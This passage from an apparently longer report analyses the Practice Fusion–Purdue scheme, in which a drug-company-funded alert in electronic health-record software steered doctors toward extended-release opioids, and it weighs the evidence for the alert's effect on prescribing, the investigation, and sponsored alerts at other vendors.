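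The rules also allowed a high pain score, but not a high opioid dose, to prompt a new treatment plan. Suppose a patient takes a high dose of opioids and rates her pain 2. The guideline advised reviewing such a patient at least every three months to consider lowering the dose if the harms outweighed the benefits. If she had no chronic pain diagnosis, neither the second nor the third alert would have fired.

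The menu steered doctors by presenting very different treatments as equals. Its alphabetical order did not favour opioids, which came seventh, but it removed the recommended sequence, in which long-acting opioids come late. A doctor who did not already know that sequence would see long-acting opioids and physical therapy as options of the same kind. Most of the options were alternatives to opioids, but by Practice Fusion's own model a few hundred extra patients would have covered Purdue's costs, so the opioid option did not have to be chosen often.

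The alert's menu had no option for a return visit. Yet the 2018 text of the measure gives "Return in two weeks for re-assessment of pain" as an example of an adequate plan, and the earlier *Physician Quality Reporting System Data Collection Sheet* (2011) required a follow-up plan to include a reassessment. The menu also had no option for continuing the current treatment, or for lowering or stopping an opioid, which the guideline advised when the drug was doing more harm than good. Leaving out the option to lower or stop an opioid suited a sponsor worried about falling doses, though the court papers do not show that anyone did so on purpose.

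The missing warnings would have cost little to add. Certified software already had to check prescriptions for drug interactions, so it could read a patient's medication list. A rule based on the guideline and the label might have looked like this:

```
OFFER long-acting opioids ONLY IF
  the pain is severe and continuous
  AND other treatments are inadequate
  AND the patient has taken a short-acting opioid daily for at least 1 week
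```

The software could have estimated the last condition from past prescriptions and asked the doctor about the other two. Even without such a rule, the alert could have included a sentence beside the opioid line advising doctors to start with a short-acting drug. Extra questions and warnings add to alert fatigue, so a designer has to choose among them, but Practice Fusion included a full questionnaire about pain and nothing about overdose.

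### Why no screen contained a false statement

Taken one at a time, the alert's screens contained no factual errors. Recording a pain score is ordinary good practice, and the BPI is an established questionnaire. Patients in persistent pain should have a follow-up plan, and doctors do use every treatment on the menu, including long-acting opioids. Prosecutors faulted the alert for omissions and departures from guidelines, but did not identify a false sentence on the screen.

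The alert misled doctors by implication. An alert appears in response to something in a patient's record, so a doctor may reasonably assume that somebody has chosen the options with such patients in mind. Nobody had checked whether a long-acting opioid made sense for the warehouse worker, and the menu included no claim that it did. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have had to read the firing rules and the menu together and compare both with a guideline that appeared on neither screen.

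The Purdue physician's list of concerns from April 5 also included the line "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". This may have been a plea to keep marketing out of medical decisions, or advice on how to hide its influence. The finished alert recommended no particular drug, which met the requirement on either reading. But notes from the companies' early design discussions recorded that, although the programme would include no specific drug treatment, prescribing EROs "will likely be one of the follow-up plans when pain scale is high".

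## Whether the alert changed prescribing

The emails show what the two companies wanted, but not whether the alert led doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids (EROs). Most published claims about the effect come from Practice Fusion's own figures, which cannot settle the question. One independent study found a small increase, which is probably real, although the study has some weaknesses.

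### What Practice Fusion reported to Purdue

Practice Fusion staff presented the first results at Purdue's headquarters on December 14, 2016. Between the launch in July and November 30, the alerts had appeared in 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. By the spring of 2019 they had gone off about 230 million times, according to the Department of Justice's statement of facts. The later figure counts alerts, not visits, and one visit could set off several, so we can't tell from the two totals how fast use was growing.

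Staff told Purdue they had seen "a general shift toward EROs from IROs" (from immediate-release to extended-release opioids) since the launch, with the biggest shift in emergency medicine, orthopedics and pain medicine. If the alerts caused the shift in emergency medicine, that would be troubling, because emergency doctors treat a lot of acute pain, for which the CDC guideline advised against EROs.

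However, the charts in the presentation showed each opioid type's share of prescriptions, and the ERO share can rise without any increase in ERO prescriptions. Suppose a group of doctors writes 90 prescriptions for IROs and 10 for EROs. In response to the CDC guideline, they cut IRO prescriptions to 70 and still write 10 for EROs. The ERO share rises from 10 percent to 12.5 percent. The guideline was still new when the alerts began, so something like this could have happened.

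The presentation also compared treatments by the share of patients who later reported less pain. EROs came last, with 39.17 percent. Among patients with chronic pain they came second to last, but the differences were tiny. About 40 percent of these patients improved on add-on drugs, 41 percent on anti-inflammatory painkillers and 42 percent on IROs. Doctors tend to give EROs to patients whose pain is severe or has resisted other drugs, so these figures are weak evidence that EROs work badly. They are better evidence of the companies' priorities, since the alerts ran for another two years after both companies had seen data in which the promoted drugs ranked last.

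### The admission that never took effect on its own

Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts "prescribed EROs at a higher rate than those that did not". A heading in the statement of facts makes the stronger claim that the alerts "resulted in additional prescriptions" of Purdue's EROs, but neither the heading nor the text below it gives a number.

The figure people usually quote comes from Practice Fusion's deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice. If prosecutors found that the company had violated the agreement and the company failed to correct the violation, it would have to admit that the alerts had "caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions" for EROs. As long as the company complied, these assertions were "not part of the factual admissions".

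Later accounts often leave out the condition. The journal article *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* reports the tens of thousands of prescriptions as fact. A client note from the law firm Bricker Graydon, *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*, does the same and attributes the figure to Practice Fusion's own analysis.

The clause shows that prosecutors inferred the extra prescriptions from "the higher rate of opioid prescriptions among providers who received" the alerts. Their estimate is only as reliable as the comparison between those providers and the ones who did not receive alerts. Practice Fusion's willingness to sign adds little support for the estimate, because a company that expects to keep a deal can accept harsh terms for breaking it.

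Another widely available figure, more than 140,000 patients prescribed opioids "following an alert", has a similar problem. It comes from a USC Schaeffer Center opinion piece, *Without Oversight, Electronic Prescribing Can Harm Patients* (2020), which reported that the alerts had led doctors to start more than 700,000 pain care plans in 2016 and 2017, 20 to 33 percent of which involved opioids. The piece gives no source for these numbers. They also cover all opioids, and many of these patients would have received an opioid without the alert.

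### Why the company's comparison is unreliable

Practice Fusion did not choose at random which doctors saw the alerts. The second and third alerts depended on a patient's pain, so doctors who treated a lot of pain saw more of them. Those doctors would also have prescribed more EROs without any alerts. This is called confounding, because a third factor, the kind of patients a doctor treated, affected both how many alerts the doctor saw and how many EROs the doctor prescribed.

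Here is an invented example in which the alerts have no effect on anyone:

| | Doctors who received alerts | Doctors who did not | ERO prescriptions per doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a lot of pain | 900 | 100 | 20 |
| Treat little pain | 300 | 700 | 1 |

Doctors who received alerts wrote an average of 15.3 ERO prescriptions each, compared with 3.4 for other doctors. The difference exists only because the group that received alerts contains more doctors who treat pain.

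The real comparison may have been worse than this, because so few providers seem to have missed the alerts. In a 2017 video quoted by Mann (2020), a co-founder of Practice Fusion said about 100,000 people logged in each day. Some of them were presumably not prescribers, so this figure does not exactly match the 97,000 providers, but any active provider who had received no alert by then was probably unusual. The Los Angeles Times interviewed a dermatologist near Atlanta who did not recall seeing the pain alert, but a dermatologist's prescribing is a poor guide to how a pain specialist would prescribe without an alert.

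A randomised trial would have shown whether the alert changed prescribing. Practice Fusion could have assigned some practices to the full alert, some to the same alert without the words "long-acting/extended release", and some to no alert. In the group with no alert, the software could have recorded when the alert would have appeared, so that analysts could compare similar patients across all three groups. Comparing the first two groups would have isolated the effect of those words, which Purdue's marketers had wanted included.

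Practice Fusion's records might still allow a good comparison without a trial. For patients who have already recorded one score of at least 4 and have no diagnosis of chronic pain, the third alert appears if the next score is 4 but not if it is 3. These patients differ by only one point on a rough scale. Analysts could check whether the increase in ERO prescribing from a score of 3 to a score of 4 was larger after July 2016 than before. As far as the court papers show, nobody ran this test.

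### An independent estimate

The best available evidence comes from Li and Zhou's study, since published in *Management Science* as *The Impact of Manipulated Clinical Decision Support Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They used federal records to identify 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alerts existed, and compared them with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other vendors' software. For each doctor, they had yearly totals of prescriptions that Medicare paid for, including long-acting opioids, the category that contains Purdue's EROs.

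Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's prescribing changed rather than how much each group prescribed. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having more pain specialists.

| Long-acting opioid claims per doctor per year | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion doctors | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

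Between the first two periods, annual claims fell by 2.5 per Practice Fusion doctor and 3.6 per comparison doctor, a difference of 1.1. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and local trends, Li and Zhou estimated that Practice Fusion doctors made 5.9 percent more claims than they otherwise would have, or about 0.8 extra per doctor per year.

From 2016 to 2018, Practice Fusion doctors on average prescribed slightly fewer long-acting opioids than doctors without the software, but more than they would have if they had cut back as fast as their neighbours. Columbia Business School's description of this result, that doctors with the biased software prescribed nearly 6 percent more than doctors without it, is therefore wrong for those years.

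The estimate also gives a rough check on the conditional admission. An extra 0.8 claims a year for each of 5,401 doctors comes to about 13,000 claims over three years. That figure excludes patients not on Medicare and the many providers outside the sample. If the effect was similar for them, "tens of thousands" is a plausible total, even though the prosecutors used a poor method to reach it.

Several of Li and Zhou's checks support the idea that the alerts caused the increase. Practice Fusion doctors did not prescribe significantly more antibiotics or antipsychotics, so they were not prescribing more of everything. The number of patients on long-acting opioids rose by 2.8 percent relative to the comparison group, with no significant change in the supply per patient. Purdue wanted the alert to bring in new patients and to keep existing patients on the drug for longer. These results fit the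 first aim but give no sign of the second.

Li and Zhou also used short-acting opioids as a check, because Purdue was not paying to promote them, and found no significant change in how often they were prescribed. This check is less convincing because the alert's menu listed short-acting opioids on the same line as long-acting ones. If the menu made doctors more willing to prescribe opioids in general, prescriptions for both kinds should have risen. The result makes more sense if some doctors switched patients from one kind to the other while others started new patients on opioids.

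There are three larger reasons for caution. First, Li and Zhou knew only which doctors had adopted the software years earlier, not which ones received an alert. Some adopters may have stopped using the software or rarely seen the third alert, which would usually make the estimated effect too small.

Second, the method assumes that without the alerts both groups would have followed parallel trends. Only three earlier years of data were available to check this, so Li and Zhou calculated how far the trends could drift apart before the effect lost statistical significance. It remained significant at the 5 percent level if the groups later drifted apart by up to three-quarters of the largest yearly drift seen before 2016, but only at the 10 percent level if they drifted by the full amount. A fairly modest difference in trends could therefore explain the result.

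Third, the gap kept growing. From 2019 to 2021, mostly after Practice Fusion had removed the alerts, its doctors made 11.6 percent more long-acting opioid claims than expected. Li and Zhou attribute this to habit. The gap persisted among doctors who moved to a new city and so probably had new patients, which is evidence against the explanation that addicted patients kept returning for more. But the gap would also have widened during the alerts and remained after their removal if Practice Fusion doctors were slower to give up these drugs for some unrelated reason.

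One result suggests that the alerts, rather than an unrelated trend, changed prescribing. In states where people searched more for "Practice Fusion" on Google in 2020 and 2021, after the settlement, the lasting effect was about 9 percent, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. There is no obvious reason for an unrelated trend to be weaker where more people had looked up the company, though the states may have differed in other ways.

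The extra cost is less certain than the number of claims. Li and Zhou estimate that Medicare spent about $2 million more a year for the doctors in their sample, based on a 15.4 percent rise in spending. The method behind that percentage can exaggerate changes when many doctors prescribe none of a drug, as many did here. With a method that handles zeros better, their estimate of the rise in days of supply fell from 11.4 to 5.2 percent. If spending also rose by only about 5 percent, the extra cost would be closer to $0.7 million a year.

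### What other prescribing software has done

An effect of this size would not be surprising, because small changes to prescribing software have altered prescribing elsewhere. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania set the default for new opioid prescriptions, the quantity that applies unless the doctor changes it, to 10 tablets in two emergency departments. The median prescription fell to 10 tablets from a much larger number. The researchers only compared prescribing before and after, so other changes at the time could have contributed. The pain alerts apparently had no default, so their effect was probably weaker.

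Alerts have a more mixed record. The review *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* describes an alert that encouraged doctors to follow opioid guidelines. The share of prescriptions that followed the guidelines rose from 12 to 31 percent at an academic practice but did not rise at a community health centre. The alert changed what doctors prescribed but not the total number of opioid prescriptions, which is also what a company would want if it hoped to convert patients from immediate-release to extended-release opioids.

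*Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts* (Duan, Lee and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,515 clinicians in California whose software began prompting them to comply with a state opioid law. Opioid prescribing fell, and orders for naloxone, which reverses overdoses, rose. The study did not randomise the prompts, and opioid prescribing was falling in many places at the time, so the prompts may not have caused the fall.

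Randomised evidence on opioid alerts is more limited. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Electronic Care Plan Alerts and Resource Utilization* included 40 patients with suspected opioid use disorder who often visited the emergency department. For half of them, an alert with a care plan appeared when they arrived. Doctors prescribed these patients lower doses of opioids, but the amount they gave during visits did not fall significantly. With 20 patients in each group, the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect.

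When a doctor receives a message may matter as much as what it says. In *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect*, Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial of letters telling doctors that they prescribed far more controlled substances than their peers, and found no measurable difference. A letter arrives when the doctor is doing something else, whereas an alert appears with the patient in the room and a treatment plan to fill in. The two cases differ in more than timing, though, because the letters also asked doctors to prescribe less and the pain alerts did not.

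### How a profitable effect can escape notice

Practice Fusion forecast a gain of 2,777 patients, or about one in 2,700 (0.037 percent) of the 7.5 million patients who set off an alert in the first five months.

Suppose that 1 percent of patients would have received an ERO anyway (an assumed figure) and that the alert raised this to 1.037 percent. To detect the difference, a randomised trial would need the following number of patients in each group:

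```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

p1 = 0.01      share receiving an ERO without the alert
p2 = 0.01037   share receiving an ERO with the alert

n ≈ 1,150,000
```

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 percent if the alert has no effect. The value 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at 80 percent. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

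The required sample size depends heavily on the assumption that 1 percent of patients would have received an ERO without the alert. If the share were only 0.1 percent, about 136,000 patients in each group would be enough, because the same number of extra patients would be easier to detect. An analyst who counted only patients new to EROs would therefore have a better chance of detecting an effect.

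An effect would be harder to detect than the formula implies, because the formula treats patients as independent and patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar treatment. The figures that Practice Fusion gave Purdue work out to about 77 patients per provider. If we also assume that 5 percent of the variation in ERO prescribing came from differences between doctors, a trial that randomised doctors would need nearly five times as many patients, or about 5.6 million in each group, which is more than Practice Fusion had in those five months.

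Harm to patients would be even harder to detect. If 1 in 100 of the extra patients overdosed, there would be about 28 overdoses among 7.5 million people. But Purdue would have earned several times what it paid for the alerts.

Li and Zhou detected an effect of roughly this relative size, partly because they compared each doctor with the same doctor's past, which removes much of the variation between doctors. They also had years of data and knew from the prosecution which vendor, drug and dates to examine. Without that knowledge, the search would be much harder. Their source data covered 190 comparable software products, so testing each for a change in the prescribing of 100 drugs would take 19,000 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent level, about 950 of these would look significant by chance alone, and a real paid alert could easily be lost among them.

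## How investigators found and proved the scheme

The investigation of Practice Fusion began with a question about software certification. In March 2017, eight months after the pain alerts went live, the U.S. Attorney's Office in Vermont sent the company a civil investigative demand. The False Claims Act lets the government use such a demand to obtain documents or answers before it sues. Practice Fusion kept the alerts running for another two years.

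### From certification to kickbacks

Much of the public record of the investigation comes from Allscripts (now Veradigm), which bought Practice Fusion. Allscripts warned investors about the demand in its annual report for 2017, while the purchase was still pending. It wrote that the demand concerned the certification of Practice Fusion's software "and related business practices", and did not mention kickbacks. That phrase could cover payments from drug companies, but Allscripts also used it about a certification inquiry into another business it had bought, so it is weak evidence that prosecutors were already asking about paid alerts.

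Practice Fusion received five more requests between April 2018 and January 2019, through a second civil demand and HIPAA subpoenas. HIPAA, a 1996 law best known for its medical privacy rules, also lets prosecutors issue subpoenas when investigating health care crimes. Their use of these subpoenas suggests that a criminal inquiry was under way by January 2019. In March 2019 the company received a subpoena from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges.

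In its report for the first quarter of 2019, Veradigm (then called Allscripts) told investors that the requests covered the Anti-Kickback Statute as well as certification. It did not say which request was the first to cover kickbacks. Prosecutors had probably asked about them by November 2018, when they lost patience with how Practice Fusion was responding.

Practice Fusion seems to have continued making deals for paid alerts after the first demand. In the civil settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that fourteen arrangements with drug companies, including Purdue, were kickbacks. The last dates from August 17, 2017, five months after the demand.

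In August 2019 Allscripts announced a tentative deal to pay $145 million. The terms still needed government approval and were likely to include a deferred prosecution agreement, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. Prosecutors filed the final agreement in January 2020.

### Whether a whistleblower was involved

There is no sign that a whistleblower's lawsuit started this case, though many False Claims Act cases begin that way. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney reported in *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth of Government's Effort* that the government had acted alone, as it had in an earlier Vermont case against the vendor Greenway Health. This rules out a whistleblower lawsuit, but an employee or a competitor could still have tipped off the government privately, and such a tip might never appear in court papers.

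A whistleblower in a different case may have helped indirectly. Brendan Delaney had sued eClinicalWorks, another vendor of health-record software, in the Vermont federal court. The U.S. Department of Justice took up the case, which was about false certification, in its *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, and prosecutors announced a settlement of about $155 million in May 2017. Bricker Graydon described the Practice Fusion investigation as an "offshoot" of the eClinicalWorks case.

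Bricker Graydon gave no source for that, but the circumstances are consistent with it. The same office ran both investigations, and both began with certification. Practice Fusion received its first demand two months before the eClinicalWorks settlement. By then, the Vermont prosecutors would have known a lot about how a vendor could cheat on the certification tests. At least three government lawyers, Owen Foster, Edward Crooke and Kelley Hauser, worked on both cases.

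However, federal prosecutors in New York sent a similar demand about software made by McKesson, another vendor, in May 2017. The government may have been checking certification across the industry. If so, it could have reached Practice Fusion without a lead from eClinicalWorks.

Prosecutors also have not explained in their announcements how an inquiry about certification became one about kickbacks. One guess is that investigators asked who was paying for the software, since Practice Fusion gave it away, and learned that the payers included drug companies.

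### How Practice Fusion responded

Practice Fusion received none of the credit that companies can get for reporting their own crimes, for reasons given in its deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice. The company did not volunteer anything about the Purdue deal, even after prosecutors had formally requested documents relating to Purdue. It told them several times that it had found "nothing troubling" from a legal or regulatory perspective. It also tried repeatedly to limit which documents it handed over, and the two sides argued about this in a series of meetings.

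Some of this conduct is ordinary, since lawyers routinely try to narrow broad requests for documents and a company under investigation has no general duty to confess. The assurances are harder to excuse, because Practice Fusion's own files contained the return-on-investment model and the emails about hiding it. The people who gave them may not have searched very thoroughly. According to the agreement, Practice Fusion promptly completed an "additional internal investigation" once charges were imminent, which implies that an earlier investigation had found less or that the company had disclosed less of what it found.

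In November 2018 prosecutors told Practice Fusion in writing that they did not regard it as cooperating. Soon afterwards they began conducting part of the investigation covertly. The agreement does not describe the covert work, but prosecutors had evidently obtained evidence from Purdue's side by January 2020. Brouwer (2020) reported in the Vermont newspaper *Seven Days* that the court filings cited internal emails from both companies, including an exchange between a Purdue employee and Purdue's chief executive. Practice Fusion would not normally have had a copy of that exchange. A company therefore gains little by limiting the documents it produces if its business partner has also kept records.

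Practice Fusion changed its conduct only after prosecutors told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to charge it. It then gave them regular presentations, produced more documents, agreed to accept responsibility and removed every alert that a drug company had paid for. If the pain alerts went off at a steady rate, about three-quarters of the 230 million appeared after the government's first demand.

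Allscripts told investors little of this. In its annual report for 2017, it said it understood that Practice Fusion responded to such matters "in a cooperative, thorough and timely manner". After news of the grand jury subpoena, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that Practice Fusion "continues to" cooperate. Practice Fusion may have been cooperating by then, but the statement omitted what had happened the previous November.

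Steven Mack, Practice Fusion's director of national accounts in 2015 and 2016, deleted hundreds of files relevant to the investigation from his work laptop, according to the Vermont prosecutors' announcement, *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. His *Plea Agreement* (2021) dates the deletions to about September 20, 2019. By then he had met prosecutors once and was due to meet them again on October 16, and his employer had told him not to delete anything.

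Mack was the first individual charged in the Purdue and Practice Fusion investigations. Prosecutors charged him with attempted obstruction, not with taking part in the kickback. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation, a $20,000 fine and 40 hours of community service with people suffering from drug addiction, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Man gets probation and $20,000 fine*. Prosecutors had recommended against prison because he cooperated. Practice Fusion's statement of facts attributes the return-on-investment model to an unnamed employee with Mack's job title, but neither it nor the plea agreement identifies the employee as Mack.

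The deletions came too late to change the outcome for Practice Fusion, whose parent company had announced the tentative settlement the month before.

### Warnings inside the companies

Several people noticed a problem long before prosecutors did. The Department of Justice's statement of facts describes three warnings, two at Practice Fusion and one at Purdue.

In April 2014, a colleague warned the sales representative then handling Purdue about the legal implications of "indicating" that Purdue had influenced clinical decisions through sponsorship. The colleague contrasted this with a marketing programme in which the software displayed a banner. This is a good distinction because a doctor can recognise a banner as an advertisement. But the warning could mean either that Practice Fusion should not let a sponsor influence clinical decisions, or only that staff should not say that one had.

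The same colleague saw the sales materials after the September 2015 meeting at Purdue's headquarters and forwarded them to someone else at Practice Fusion. The colleague wrote that the proposal had "shifted to a commercial focus", that several things in it were incorrect, and that marketing staff had attended instead of Purdue's outcomes staff, who would normally deal with research. The colleague understood what was happening but did not ask the recipient to act, ending the message with "Please do not share. Just be aware". The statement does not record whether the recipient was a lawyer or had any power to stop the deal.

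The third warning came from a Purdue lawyer, who was better placed to act. She attended the meeting of December 14, 2016, at which Practice Fusion presented its first results. She expressed reservations, noted that the alerts had not been through appropriate legal review at Purdue, and considered "pausing" the programme. Purdue then asked Practice Fusion for materials to review, but those the director of national accounts collected did not explain the programme's commercial objective. The alerts kept running for more than two years.

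None of these warnings changed the alerts, nor did the June 2016 objection from Purdue's in-house physician. Practice Fusion staff seem to have treated the legal risk mainly as a reason to be careful about what they put in writing.

### What the evidence proved

Prosecutors had to connect four facts: Purdue paid Practice Fusion, the payment was meant to increase prescriptions, Purdue's marketers influenced the alert, and Practice Fusion knew this was wrong. The evidence for each could have an innocent explanation.

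| Fact | Main evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A contract for $959,700 that named Purdue as "the funding source" | A software company charged for its work |
| Purpose | The return-on-investment model, the call notes defining success, and the complaint about "Rx lift" | Sales staff told a client what it wanted to hear |
| Influence over design | Emails in which marketers asked for extended-release opioids and received a draft that listed them | A client commented on a draft and a physician approved the change |
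| Knowledge | The 2014 warning, the removal of the forecast from the slides, and the admission that staff understood the rule | Staff were tidying a presentation and misunderstood the law |

The payment was the easiest fact to prove and the least incriminating. Companies may lawfully pay for software, and the contract stated who was paying. To prove the scheme, investigators had to connect the payment to the other three facts.

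The innocent explanations are much less convincing together than separately. If Practice Fusion was simply charging for its work, it had no need to justify the price by citing the value of extra opioid prescriptions. If its medical staff were making the clinical decisions, Purdue's marketers had no need to approve the alert's logic. And if the sales forecast was harmless exaggeration, staff had no need to remove it from the slides.

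Knowledge is often the hardest of these to prove, because people who know they are breaking the law tend not to write it down. In this case, Practice Fusion's staff told colleagues to keep the forecast out of the proposal, and those instructions became evidence that the forecast existed and that they did not want it in writing. Staff at both companies had also read the CDC guideline while developing the alert, so they could not say they had departed from it out of ignorance.

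Prosecutors also avoided the statistical problems of measuring the alert's effect on prescribing, since the offence did not require one.

The evidence was never tested at trial. Practice Fusion agreed that the facts established the charges "beyond a reasonable doubt", but in a document its lawyers had negotiated to avoid a trial. Purdue's guilty plea to the same conspiracy adds some support, although Purdue also had much larger charges to settle. The emails are stronger evidence than either admission, because most of the people who wrote them were trying to close a sale or finish a project and were not writing with prosecutors in mind.

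### Why the safeguards missed it

Certification testers checked whether the software could run a decision-support rule and show the resulting message. They did not judge whether a vendor's rules were medically sound or ask who had chosen the wording. A vendor could also add new alerts after the test, as Practice Fusion did in July 2016.

Testers could apparently miss problems even in features they were supposed to check, such as the gap in record exports that Practice Fusion allegedly hid from its certifier. In *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, the Vermont prosecutors also alleged that the company disabled access to the export feature after certification, so doctors had to ask Practice Fusion for the data. If a vendor can mislead a certifier about whether a feature exists, the certifier is unlikely to discover why a drug company wanted a particular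 line in a menu.

The contract made the arrangement look legitimate. It included a promise to follow national guidelines and called for a kickoff meeting and regular progress meetings on a "RWE Study" (real-world evidence, meaning research based on data from ordinary care). An auditor who found these meetings in a calendar would have taken them for research. The statement of facts mentions no outsider responsible for checking that the companies kept their promises.

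Doctors had the most opportunities to notice the scheme. Tens of thousands of them saw the alerts, but their number did not help because they all saw the same unremarkable screens. The Vermont prosecutors wrote that the companies had presented the alerts as "objective medical guidance". To detect the scheme, a doctor would have had to notice that a warning was missing, and then guess that a payment was the reason. The statement of facts mentions no complaint from a doctor.

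To be certified, Practice Fusion's software had to let doctors look up who funded the alert, but the court papers do not show what it displayed. Even if the entry had accurately named Purdue, doctors would not have learned from it that the money came from marketing budgets or that marketers had edited the draft.

Purdue's legal review came five months after launch, when stopping the alerts would have meant abandoning a programme that Purdue had almost finished paying for. The review also relied for information on the director of national accounts, who had earned a commission on the deal and had little reason to volunteer its commercial purpose. The lawyers could have learned that purpose from Purdue's marketing staff, who had stated it on internal forms.

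Allscripts also had a chance to find the problem before it bought Practice Fusion in February 2018. Buyers normally examine a business first, and Allscripts knew that prosecutors were already investigating this one. It is unclear whether its lawyers looked at the paid alerts. The only government demand that Allscripts described at the time was about certification, so the lawyers may have focused on that instead. The alerts ran for about another year after the purchase.

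### The document archives

Practice Fusion's agreement required it to publish the documents behind the statement of facts on a public website at its own expense. By April 2020 the site had more than 400 documents, including emails, presentations and contracts. Practice Fusion had to remove personal information, trade secrets and anything that identified Purdue, unless prosecutors said Purdue's identity no longer needed protection. Readers could use the collection to check whether the statement of facts quoted an email fairly. Because prosecutors had to agree on which documents it included, readers were unlikely to find evidence there that prosecutors had overlooked.

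The duty to host the documents ended with the agreement on April 13, 2023, under the *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022), which resolved a dispute over the company's treatment of its outside reviewer. It is unclear whether the site has stayed up since then. The agreement and the statement of facts are still on the Department of Justice's website, but they quote only short passages from the emails.

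A second archive may fill the gap. When a federal court sentenced Purdue in April 2026, it required the company to host a public repository of documents about the criminal charges, one of which was the conspiracy with Practice Fusion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* gave no opening date or address for it. Purdue's files could be especially useful for learning what its lawyers asked for in the winter of 2016–17 and how they interpreted the answers.

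## Other paid alerts, other vendors and the limits of kickback law

Purdue's contract was the ninth of fourteen sponsored arrangements that Practice Fusion made with drug companies between November 2013 and August 2017. Practice Fusion settled civil claims over the other thirteen without admitting anything about them. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* gives their dates but not the sponsors or the drugs. Florence, in *Navigating Relationships With Practice Support and Other Tech Vendors*, counted fourteen drug companies, but the settlement lists fourteen arrangements, two of them under one contract, so there may have been fewer sponsors.

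As with Purdue, the government alleged that sponsors helped design the alerts, including helping to choose the guidelines. It also alleged that the alerts "did not always reflect accepted medical standards". In at least one case, Practice Fusion's legal department had noted that the guidance behind an alert was "not the gold standard".

That remark shows someone at the company had noticed a weak source, but the settlement does not record which drug it concerned or what the lawyers did next. A guideline can also fall short of the gold standard and still be respectable, since medical societies publish conflicting guidelines. A sponsor that can choose among them has a reason to pick the one that recommends treating the most patients. The alert would then cite a real guideline accurately, so a doctor who looked it up would find nothing wrong.

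The government alleged that "in some instances" the companies had designed alerts to encourage prescriptions of a particular product or class, not that all thirteen alerts were medically unsound. The $118.6 million settlement doesn't help measure the harm from the alerts, because it also covered false certification and the parties did not divide it between the two. Only the states' share, about $5.3 million, was for the alerts alone.

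### When a sponsor's interest matches the patient's

The Docnotes blog post *When sponsored CDS is a crime* describes two sponsored Practice Fusion alerts that may have helped patients. One was a vaccination reminder, possibly for influenza or HPV (a virus that can cause cervical cancer). The writer, a former Allscripts executive who later drafted certification rules at ONC, recalled that it followed the evidence and that more patients got vaccinated, but gave no figures. The other was meant to help doctors recognise Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder so rare that most family doctors never see a case. Practice Fusion listed the funder as Genzyme, which sells a treatment for the disease.

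It is unclear whether either alert was among the thirteen. If one was, the government's civil claims covered alerts that were good for patients as well as alerts that were not.

A sponsor earns roughly the same from each extra patient, however much the patient benefits, but the benefit to each new patient usually shrinks as an alert's rule takes in more people. In 2008, a company that sold a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, offered to pay Allscripts for an alert about patients who might need a statin and had not been offered one. The alert would have cited good evidence and named no brand. Suppose the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks. It would then prevent five among 100 patients with a 20 percent risk of a heart attack over the next ten years, but only one among 100 patients with a 4 percent risk, all of whom would have to take the pills and put up with any side effects. The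 sponsor would sell the same number of pills to both groups. Its interests match those of the high-risk patients but perhaps not those of the low-risk ones, so it matters a lot who sets the risk threshold for the alert.

Public health officials have already set the threshold for recommending a vaccine. An auditor can compare the alert with the official schedule, and a sponsor that wanted to stretch the rule would have to depart from the schedule openly. For Gaucher disease, a diagnostic test comes between the alert and the drug. If an alert flags 1,000 patients and only ten have the disease, the other 990 spend time on a blood test but aren't prescribed the drug. The pain alerts had neither protection. No test can confirm that a patient needs an extended-release opioid, and the nearest thing to an official threshold was the drug's label, which the alerts did not apply.

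Even if every sponsored alert is medically sound, the set of alerts doctors see can be skewed. Drug companies have a reason to pay for alerts that lead to a prescription, but much less reason to pay for one that advises stopping a drug or trying exercise first. Doctors heed only so many alerts, so each sponsored one makes them a little less likely to heed the others.

The offers seem to have been common. Another company wanted to sponsor an Allscripts alert about untreated high blood pressure, for which it sold several drugs, and the writer's counterparts at other software companies described similar offers. Allscripts set up a committee to review the proposals, and the writer did not remember any of them going live. This is one person's recollection, published on the day the Practice Fusion settlement became public, and the writer disclosed that a son had worked at Practice Fusion as an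 engineer. Still, it suggests that drug companies were trying to pay vendors for alerts years before Purdue found one that accepted.

### Which way the money went in other vendor cases

Federal prosecutors have accused several other health-record software vendors of kickbacks. In most of these cases, the vendor paid to win customers, and the payments did not affect the software's advice about patients.

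eClinicalWorks, for example, allegedly paid customers to promote its product. The payments came to $392,000, according to Healthcare Dive, which is tiny next to the $155 million settlement. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* is mainly about cheating on certification. Software had to be able to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database, and eClinicalWorks allegedly just typed in the 16 codes that the test required. Prosecutors made a similar pair of allegations against Greenway Health in the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*.

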